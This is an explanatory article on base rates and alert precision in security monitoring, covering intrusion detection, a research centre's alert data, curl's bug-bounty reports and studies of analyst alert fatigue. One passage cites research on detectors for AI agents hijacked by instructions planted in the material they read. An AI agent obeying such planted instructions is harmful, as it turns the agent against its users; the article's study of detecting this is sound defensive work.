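# Base rates and the precision of AI security tools that check their own findings

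## Why are most security alerts false when attacks are rare?

Computers record activity such as logins, file accesses, network connections and commands. Security monitoring means searching those records for signs of an attack. No team could read them all, so organisations run programs called detectors, which examine each event and raise an alert if it looks like an attack. In a first review called triage, a person then decides whether the alert deserves investigation. In large organisations, the people who do triage work in a security operations centre (SOC). Other tools search code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Each of their reports is called a finding, meaning a claim that a particular flaw exists, which someone has to confirm or reject.

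Almost everything that both kinds of tool examine is harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless material can produce more false reports than there are real attacks or flaws to find. Many newer tools run on the large language models behind AI chatbots and test their own findings before a person sees them. Whether this self-check helps enough depends on how common false reports are without it, which can be calculated.

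### Four outcomes, five quantities

A detector's verdict on an event can turn out in four ways. An alert on a real attack is a true positive (TP), and an alert on a harmless event is a false positive (FP). Silence on a harmless event is a true negative (TN). Silence on a real attack is a false negative (FN), in other words a missed attack. Counts of the four outcomes, over a day or over a test, yield these quantities:

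| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | share of all events that are attacks | (TP + FN) / all events |
| Recall | share of attacks that raise an alert | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | share of harmless events that raise an alert | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | share of alerts that are real | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False share | share of alerts that are false | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − precision |

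Recall is measured only on attacks, and the false positive rate only on harmless events, so a tester can measure each on a separate set of examples without knowing how common attacks are. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, does depend on how common attacks are, and it is the rate that the person working through the alerts sees.

### Axelsson's installation

The standard worked example is in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging switched on, it might produce 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Axelsson supposed two intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave, that each would appear in about ten records. Twenty of the million daily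 records would then belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

If the records are grouped into events of ten, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions and 99,998 are harmless. A detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events produces about one false alarm a day. Two of its three daily alerts are then real, so its precision is about 67%. With a more realistic recall of 0.7, the detector catches 1.4 intrusions a day on average and still raises about one false alarm, so its precision is 1.4 / 2.4, or about 58%.

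A false positive rate as low as 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day at this site. Even if the detector never misses an intrusion, only two of its 102 daily alerts are real, a precision of about 2%. The officer might have time to check all 102, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, but Axelsson inferred from studies of process automation and plant control that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

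The effect also appears with less extreme numbers. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, used where harmless cases outnumber attacks by 100 to 1. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Expecting most of its alerts to be correct because of those two rates is the base-rate fallacy, which means judging the evidence without accounting for how rare attacks are. In the paper's survey of researchers who had published on machine learning in security, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy is frequent in the field's publications. The paper's own review of 30 papers found it fully present in only 10%, so the respondents may be judging their field too harshly, at least for the leading conferences that published those papers.

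Overall accuracy hides the problem. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alert would classify about 99,998 of every 100,000 events correctly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because true negatives dominate the score and are of no use to anyone.

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Papers in this literature use "false alarm rate" for both the false positive rate and the false share, which can differ greatly. In Axelsson's first case, the same detector has a false positive rate of 0.001% and a false share of 33% on the same day. The journal version of the argument, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), defines the phrase as the false positive rate but, within two pages, uses "50% false alarm rate" to mean that half of the alarms are false.

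Erbacher found that some published definitions of the false alarm rate divide by the number of harmless events and others by the number of alerts. Some papers count missed attacks in the numerator, although a missed attack raises no alarm. Others average the false positive and false negative rates, or add them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the measurement in terms of a given environment and a particular time frame, which introduces a count per day or per month. Weather forecasters have had the same trouble. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction to an earlier article by the same researchers, reports that 10 of 26 meteorological papers used the two terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It is safest to check whether the denominator is harmless events or alerts.

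### The formula and its odds form

Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for reversing a conditional probability, turns the counting into a formula. A test on known attacks gives the probability of an alert, given an attack. The officer wants the reverse, the probability of an attack, given an alert. That is the share of all events that are attacks with alerts, divided by the share of all events that have alerts for any reason. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

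$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With π = 0.00002, r = 1 and f = 0.00001, the numerator is 0.00002 and the denominator is very nearly 0.00003, so precision is about two thirds, matching the count. Even a tiny false positive rate lowers precision this much because the formula multiplies it by 1 − π, here 0.99998, and recall by only π, here 0.00002.

The same rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is not so, so a precision of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Dividing precision by the false share cancels the bottom of the fraction and leaves

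$$\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{false share}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

An alert multiplies the odds that an event is an attack by r/f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. This is the likelihood ratio (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003), or how many times more likely an alert is on an attack than on a harmless event. In Axelsson's installation, the odds before any alert are about 1 to 50,000. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, so an alert raises the odds to 2 to 1. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and an alert raises the odds to 1 to 50.

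Medicine uses the same calculation. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, consider an eye scan for glaucoma in a group of patients of whom about 2.5% have the disease. The scan has a likelihood ratio of 20, so a positive result moves the odds of glaucoma from about 1:39 to about 1:2, a probability of roughly 34% (the published figure is 38% because the calculation rounds the odds before multiplying). Their guide for clinicians classes any ratio above 10 as large and often conclusive, but a detector at Axelsson's site needs a ratio of 50,000 for an alert to be as likely true as false.

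The table gives precision for a detector with perfect recall, so every figure is a ceiling.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Precision exceeds one half when the false positive rate is below the base rate times recall. The columns also show how a detector can do well in a test and poorly in real use. Erbacher mentions a test collection in which 40% of the samples were attacks, so even a false positive rate of 1 in 100 would leave precision near 99%.

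### Why recall matters so little to precision

Doubling recall improves the odds that an alert is real exactly as much as halving the false positive rate. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 70% of attacks can improve those odds by a factor of 1.43 at most. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves them by a factor of 100. At Axelsson's site, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, raising recall from 70% to 100% lifts precision from 1.4% to 2.0%. Keeping recall at 70% and cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 lifts precision to 58%.

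In practice, detection rates and false alarm rates move together, because most detectors score each event and raise an alert above some threshold. A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses more attacks. At Axelsson's site, a detector strict enough to reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 17% even if it caught only one intrusion in ten. That is more than eight times the precision of the detector that catches every intrusion with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. But analysts could not tell from the alert queue that the stricter detector was missing nine intrusions in ten.

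When Axelsson compared the published results of the time with the required false positive rate, only a handful of detectors came close. Several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, and some of those still had recall below 70%. The best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, was among those that came close, but that test used simulated traffic, and Axelsson left open how well the result would carry over to real networks. Two decades later, Erbacher put the false positive rate of most machine-learning detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

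### What the result rests on

The formula is a theorem, but the 2% and 66% figures also depend on what counts as an event, how the detector decides, the assumption that its error rates stay constant, and a guess about how often intrusions occur.

Axelsson treated ten records as one event. If the detector instead judged every record separately, with perfect recall and the same false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would flag all twenty intrusion records and about ten harmless ones, so precision per record would still be two thirds. But the twenty intrusion records come from only two intrusions, and the harmless ones are probably unrelated to one another. An officer who grouped the alerts into incidents would have about twelve to investigate, and only two of them, or 17%, would be real.

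Erbacher's update of the argument uses an even smaller unit, the network packet. A site receiving 2.5 terabytes a day (a figure from 2011) handles about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raise false alarms, the site gets about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, it needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. No site would run a detector this way. A tool that raised at most one alert per connection would have far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and Erbacher acknowledges that data grouped into sessions are less troublesome.

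Axelsson also assumed a single yes-or-no decision per event, with all intrusions equally easy to catch. But an intruder using a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than ten records, which gives a detector several chances to catch the intrusion and lets it combine weak evidence. Axelsson conceded that the scenario fits such attacks less well and applied it to quicker ones, often arriving over the network, that can't be observed for long.

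The assumption of fixed error rates is easier to miss. One can measure r and f in a laboratory and apply the formula at any base rate, provided that the attacks and the harmless events are of the same kind in the laboratory and in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated precision for detectors that watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share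 of hard cases among the harmless sessions, precision moved between 0.039 and 0.117 with the base rate still at 2%. So f depends on the harmless sessions as well as the detector, and a site with many odd but legitimate sessions will have a higher f than the laboratory measured.

Recall can shift in the same way. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and it caught 96% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 85%, because it had partly learned to recognize where an app came from.

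The least certain input is the number of intrusions. Axelsson had no measurements and said only that one or two a day did not seem unreasonable. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 67% at two intrusions a day, 95% at twenty a day, and 17% at one every five days. Axelsson called these probabilities subjective and left measuring them to future work.

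## How common are real attacks and real flaws in the queues that people review?

Axelsson had to guess how often intrusions happen, because organisations rarely publish what their monitoring finds. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its nine-member SOC looks after a network with more than 17,000 active users. The researchers collected the alerts that Zeek, the centre's open-source network monitor, raised between April 2018 and July 2022, with some gaps, and compared them with the SOC's own investigation reports on successful attacks.

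### Four years of alerts at one research centre

Zeek raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days. The daily average was about 134,000 until August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020, by which time the SOC had refined its rules. In the later period a special router also blocked the sources of some alerts automatically. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of that period by cause:

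| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

An attack counted as successful if the intruder compromised a system or caused damage. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by a company the centre hired to test its defences. The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because the researchers classified an alert only when they had clear evidence.

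Before rounding, successful attacks account for 0.008% of alerts, or about 1 in 13,000. Nearly all of those alerts came from one break-in. In November 2021 an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. Zeek raised no alert before or during the break-in. The intruder then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts in under four hours. The other two successful attacks of the period produced 13 alerts between them. Without the scanning and password guessing, the share would have been about 1 in 1.1 million.

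Over the whole four years the SOC recorded 11 successful attacks, or roughly one every four months, while Axelsson assumed two a day at a much smaller site. At the SOC's rate, even a detector that raised one false alarm a day would have a precision below 1%. But if failed attempts count as intrusions, Axelsson's assumption was far too low for a network like NCSA's, where about 6,800 alerts a day came from attempts that the router blocked.

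Zeek detected seven of the 11 attacks. Account owners noticed two of the others, and other tools or outside parties alerted the SOC to the remaining two. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account. Researchers log in to NCSA from all over the world, so a thief with a valid password looks much like a traveling user. An analyst could have reviewed every Zeek alert perfectly and still missed these four. The 11 are only the attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and Yang and colleagues accept that the unknown alerts may include others.

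Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is biased, which may limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Parts of NCSA's network are open to outside researchers, so hostile and legitimate connections can both come from anywhere. A company with a strict firewall would probably see a different mix, with fewer failed attempts. The data also leave out alerts from software that monitors individual computers, which might have caught some of the stolen accounts.

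The percentages also depend on how Zeek groups events. If an outsider scans 200 machines, Zeek may record a single alert. When the researchers expanded these summary alerts into one alert per targeted machine, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

### What counts as real

People who work in SOCs often say that nearly all their alerts are false. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) investigated what they mean. In a survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The study examined perceptions, so the 99% in its title is not based on a count of alerts.

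The interviewees separated false alarms, which had no security event behind them, from benign triggers, which were correct alerts that the organisation had reason to ignore. False alarms often came from rules that were written too loosely. A benign trigger might correctly report a vulnerable version of Java on a machine that has to keep it because an old system depends on it. The interviewees said most of their "false positives" were benign triggers. In an earlier interview study, SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem, and this had puzzled researchers. Those staff may have counted benign triggers as correct alerts.

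The precision of NCSA's alerts from the later period depends heavily on which alerts count as real. It was 0.008% if only successful attacks count, at least 27% if failed attempts also count, and at least 76% if every alert whose rule matched correctly counts. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers included in the last figure were notices that Zeek's own logging had failed, which are not security events in any ordinary sense. If they don't count as real, precision falls to about 59%.

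A rule's author can reasonably claim the highest of these figures, but someone working through the queue cares whether an alert needs action. Benign triggers do not need action, and neither do scans that the router has already blocked, although a failed attempt can be an early warning. About a month before the database break-in, the same attacker scanned NCSA's machines on five separate days and set off five alerts.

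A better rule can remove false alarms, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation that the alert may not contain. To identify benign triggers at NCSA, the researchers worked through each category of alert with two SOC analysts, drew up lists of addresses that were safe to ignore, and questioned users and administrators. They still found 384 internal addresses that were scanning other machines for no documented reason. Some turned out to be scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router and never documented.

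### Reports of flaws in curl

Software projects review a different kind of queue, which holds reports from people who believe they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Many projects run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. One of the best records of such a queue comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is also built into many other products. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the reports curl receives for years.

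The curl project received 477 reports from April 2019 to October 2024, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024). Its security team accepted 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 (19%) described bugs with no effect on security, and 311 (65%) described no bug at all. Stenberg did not mind the worst reports much, since the team could dismiss them in a few minutes, but long, well-argued reports that were wrong took more time.

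Language models made reports like that easy to write. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", worthless text from a language model. Excluding those would raise the share of genuine reports to only about 6%, so they can't account for the whole fall in that share. Stenberg suspected that many of the other bad reports were also written by AI, but could not be sure.

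AI tools were finding real flaws in the same period. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of December 13, 2025 that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that AI tools had discovered all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The following month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg said that some described true bugs but none described a vulnerability, as quoted in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (TechRadar, 2026). The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad ones. It also left HackerOne, the commercial platform that had handled its reports, but returned to it in March.

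Later reports were much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, as high as before the slop or slightly higher. The remaining reports were also more likely than before to describe an ordinary bug. Later in the year, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically vanished since the spring and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in more than six years, from 2019 to mid-2025.

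The tools had improved at around the same time as curl stopped paying bounties. Stenberg mainly credited the tools, telling the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that many other projects had seen the same change. People from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, confirmed the trend when Stenberg asked on social media. They can't all have stopped paying bounties that winter, so better tools are the likelier cause. The poll was informal, though, and reached only people who saw the question.

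Although precision had recovered, the workload had not returned to its old level. Stenberg reported in his weekly letter of April 18, 2026 that a new submission arrived every 20 hours on average, or about 36 a month. At 15% precision, around 30 of those are not vulnerabilities, compared with about six a month from 2019 to 2024. The real vulnerabilities also take work, since someone has to fix each one and write a public notice about it.

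The dispute over what counts as real, which complicates alerts, also arose over vulnerability reports in November 2026. The curl project had signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. The service's first message listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, most with code to reproduce the problem. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the proposed fix for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for genuine problems of any kind. Bugs that were not vulnerabilities made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports earlier in 2026. Stenberg thought the findings were of high quality but were labelled as vulnerabilities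 much too readily.

The 11% depends partly on the maintainers' standards. The project had been getting stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so a scanner with identical output could score worse in November 2026 than in 2024. Even before that, it was hard to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was just a bug and withdrew the confirmation.

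### Why other programmes paused or tightened their intake

Other organisations changed their rules in 2026 for one of two reasons: too many bad reports, or too many good ones.

Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI and T-Mobile, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In May, *Raising the bar*, by the code-hosting company GitHub, described a sharp increase in reports that showed no real effect on security, some of them based on attack scenarios that proved unworkable on inspection. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. It also closes reports on subjects it has already ruled out, which can damage the sender's reputation score, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning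 software maintainers in junk security reports*.

*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reported that Google's reward programme for open-source software would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. In the words it quoted, Google made a narrower request for "higher-quality proof", so that staff could concentrate on the most serious threats. Google also changed its rewards for flaws in Chrome and Android that spring. SecurityWeek reported that individual payments might fall, but that Google expected its total for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025.

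The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software, stopped taking submissions on March 27 for the opposite reason. HackerOne (2026), which hosts it, said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, lost its bounty funding as a result and suspended its own programme (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

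Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Every copy of a report may be accurate, and a study of precision might count them all as real, but only the first helps the maintainers. The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. From October 26 they asked people to report less serious flaws in public, hoping that outsiders would help assess them.

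### A precision figure belongs to a stage

The share of real items is about 2,000 times as high in curl's queue (15%) as in NCSA's (0.008%). Much of the gap comes from the work done on each item before it reaches the queue. Someone who reports a flaw in curl has, at least in principle, searched the code, found something suspicious and written an argument that it is a flaw, whereas a Zeek alert means only that some network traffic matched a rule.

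Within one organisation, too, the share of real items rises as material passes through successive filters, and the precision of each filter is the base rate for the next. NCSA's alerts are generated from connection records that take up several orders of magnitude more space than the alerts do, and nearly all of those records are harmless. Among the alerts, about 1 in 13,000 came from a successful attack. Automatic blocking then handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day for people, of which roughly 1 in 7,100 came from a successful attack. If an analyst could dismiss 99% of those and keep every real one, about 1.4% of the cases passed on for fuller investigation would be real.

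The share of real items in a queue determines how much a second check has to achieve. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a check on NCSA's remaining alerts needs a likelihood ratio of about 7,100 to reach 50% precision, where half the items it passes are real. A check on curl's reports from spring 2026 needs a ratio of about 6. Reaching 50% precision is therefore much harder with NCSA's alerts than with curl's reports, where it is a fairly modest result.

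## What do false alarms do to the people who review them?

Even with automatic blocking, a team of nine at NCSA still had about 13,800 alerts a day. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, reviewing each one would take 1,150 hours of work a day, so most can get no more than a glance. Security staff call the effect on reviewers alert fatigue.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the rate at which analysts label harmless events as malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A security operations center has alert fatigue when any of these exceeds a limit that the center chooses. The share of uninvestigated alerts is easy to count, but the survey relies on analysts' self-reports for the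 fall in accuracy.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. They can also destroy reviewers' trust in alerts, so that they answer slowly or not at all. They may worsen judgement, so that reviewers look at a real attack and dismiss it. Over months, they may contribute to burnout. A SOC can have one of these problems without the others, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) repeats much-quoted figures from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection tools. SOC teams in that survey reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, said they could not deal with 67% of them, and put the share of false positives at 83%. These figures are respondents' estimates, and they can't show whether people judged the remaining 33% any worse.

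### An experiment with login alerts

Layman and Roden ran the kind of experiment on false alarms that Axelsson had lacked, and reported it in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). In 2019 they recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing students' mailing lists and security courses.

Each volunteer played a junior analyst and reviewed 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. An alert might show logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. That could mean a stolen password, but a mobile connection or a virtual private network can also make a user appear to be in another city. The volunteer had a playbook that listed travel times and other clues, and chose whether to escalate each alert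 to a senior analyst.

One group saw 25 true alerts and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). Nobody told the volunteers these proportions or whether their answers were right. Excluding one volunteer who failed an attention check left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

| Result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated (recall), median | 83% | 86% |
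| Escalated alerts that were true (precision), median | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

Most of the fall in precision follows from the mix of alerts, not from worse judgement. In a queue with equal numbers of true and false alerts, 80% precision means a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone with the same skill who reviewed 7 true and 43 false alerts would have odds of 28 to 43, a precision of about 39%. The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%. The two groups also judged nearly the same share of alerts correctly.

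The volunteers may still have become somewhat less cautious. One in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". But that is a sensible policy when a missed attack does more harm than a wasted check, and it isn't a sign of fatigue.

Mean recall was 69% in the 86% group and 78% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Each volunteer in the 86% group had only seven true alerts, so each miss lowered that volunteer's recall by 14 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a real drop in recall.

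The extra time is better established. The 86% group took about 40% longer than the 50% group, and the difference was highly significant. Layman and Roden suggest that people verify more when they can't trust a system, or that this group saw too few true alerts to learn what one looks like. Clearing a false alert may also take longer than escalating a true one, but they did not compare the two. The median volunteer took roughly 40 seconds per true alert escalated in the 50% group and about three minutes in the 86% group.

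The two groups reported similar workload, frustration and confidence, and nobody spent much more than half an hour on the alerts, so these effects were not fatigue in the sense of people being worn down. Layman and Roden defend their inexperienced sample by saying that SOCs often give triage to novices. That is reasonable, but the task was still short, and an analyst who has seen false alarms all day for a year may behave differently.

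### When real attacks are very rare

In most SOCs, fewer than 14% of alerts are real. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested how the attack rate affects detection, using email rather than alerts. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

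Layman and Roden took this to mean that recall may not fall until real attacks become very rare. That would reconcile the results of the two experiments, although they used different tasks. If it is right, attacks are rare enough among live alerts for recall to fall. About 1 in 7,100 of NCSA's remaining alerts came from a successful attack, a far lower rate than either experiment tested.

Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox". As a filter stops more attacks, the remaining attacks become rarer among the messages people see, and people get worse at noticing them. A check that removes false alerts instead of attacks makes real alerts more common in the queue, so it ought to help the reviewer, provided it doesn't also discard many real ones.

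Rare attacks are also harder for people to learn to recognize. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 38 people to pick out threats from lists of 25 network events. Threats made up 12% of events in training for one group and 52% for the other. Both groups then took the same test, in which 32% of events were threats. The group trained on fewer threats caught 37% of the threats in the test, and the other group caught 81%.

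The trainees had to discover that a threat was an event started by an outsider and accompanied by an alert. After each list they learned how many mistakes they had made, but not which events they had got wrong. People in the 52% group reported using both clues. Those in the 12% group relied more on the word "malicious" in an event's description, which was not a reliable sign of a threat.

In the final test, the false positive rate was 4% for the group trained on few threats and 8% for the other, a difference that was not significant. Combined with the hit rates, these figures imply that a little over 80% of the events each group flagged were threats. A supervisor who looked only at precision would have thought the groups equally good, although the group trained on few threats missed three times as many threats as the other.

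### Ignoring alarms that are usually wrong

Psychologists who study other kinds of alarm call the loss of trust caused by false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a habit called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

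Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when nothing separates true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random. On average, the person catches about 6 true alarms, misses 19 and is right about 62 or 63 of the 100. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 times. Answering every alarm would catch all 25 true ones but waste 75 responses. If a missed attack does much more harm than a wasted response, as it usually does in security, answering everything is best, and matching cuts the detector's recall by about three quarters.

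Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that the effect of false alarms depends on whether people can check an alarm. In their four experiments, 256 people monitored quality control in a simulated chemical plant while doing another task, and the precision of the alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

Participants in the first experiment could not check anything. When only 10% of alarms were true, they answered only about 16% of them by the second half. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring such alarms was rational, because either kind of wrong decision lost them the same number of points.

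The second experiment let participants open the underlying data, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. People whose alarms had 10% precision checked nearly every one, although most were false, and made the right decision 98% of the time. But people whose alarms had precision of 50% or lower completed about 19% fewer orders in the other task than the corresponding groups in the first experiment. When a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a further task in the last experiment, however, changed how people responded.

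People whose alarms had 90% precision often accepted them without checking. They made the right decision only 87% of the time, which was worse than people with less precise alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes this kind of complacency as the opposite failure to distrust and a particular problem for busy operators.

The laboratory checks always gave the correct answer, but security analysts seldom have checks that reliable. If an alert is a benign trigger, the fact that explains it may be known only to a colleague. Reviewing such an alert is closer to the first experiment, where people gave up on unreliable alarms, than to the second.

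### How accurate are working analysts?

Professionals know their networks and have tools that students lack. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six real cases from their own SOC, which serves German-speaking Europe. The cases were weeks old so that nobody would remember them. Two were real threats and four were classed as false positives. Analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to decide whether each was a real threat and explain why.

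The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed a case about software developers' network traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless. In other cases, analysts repeated the alert's name or copied the tool's message, and the graders did not accept these as explanations. Several analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in the list of the organisation's machines. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations.

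Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts were working from intuition or could not put their reasons into words, but accept that some may have known the cause and described it badly. Time was also short, and all but one analyst used the full half hour. In an earlier exercise they discuss, four analysts got 36 of 40 decisions right, with a median of ten minutes per alert.

The analysts' 83% accuracy is a poor guide to how they would do on a real queue, because a third of these cases were real threats. They recognised the real threats in 19 of 24 decisions and called a harmless case real in 5 of 48, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. If one alert in 100 were real, about 7% of the alerts such analysts passed on would be real. Six hand-picked cases are too few to support a precise figure, and their labels are uncertain because the paper classes one case as a false positive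 but describes it as a true alarm in a footnote.

### Analysts who do not complain

In the interview study that puzzled other researchers, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), 15 of 18 SOC analysts and managers from six industries said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's summary says that nobody considered them a major issue, but its detailed results show that 12.5% of the analysts and 20% of the managers raised the problem. A much more common complaint, mentioned by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that staff could not see what was connected to their network.

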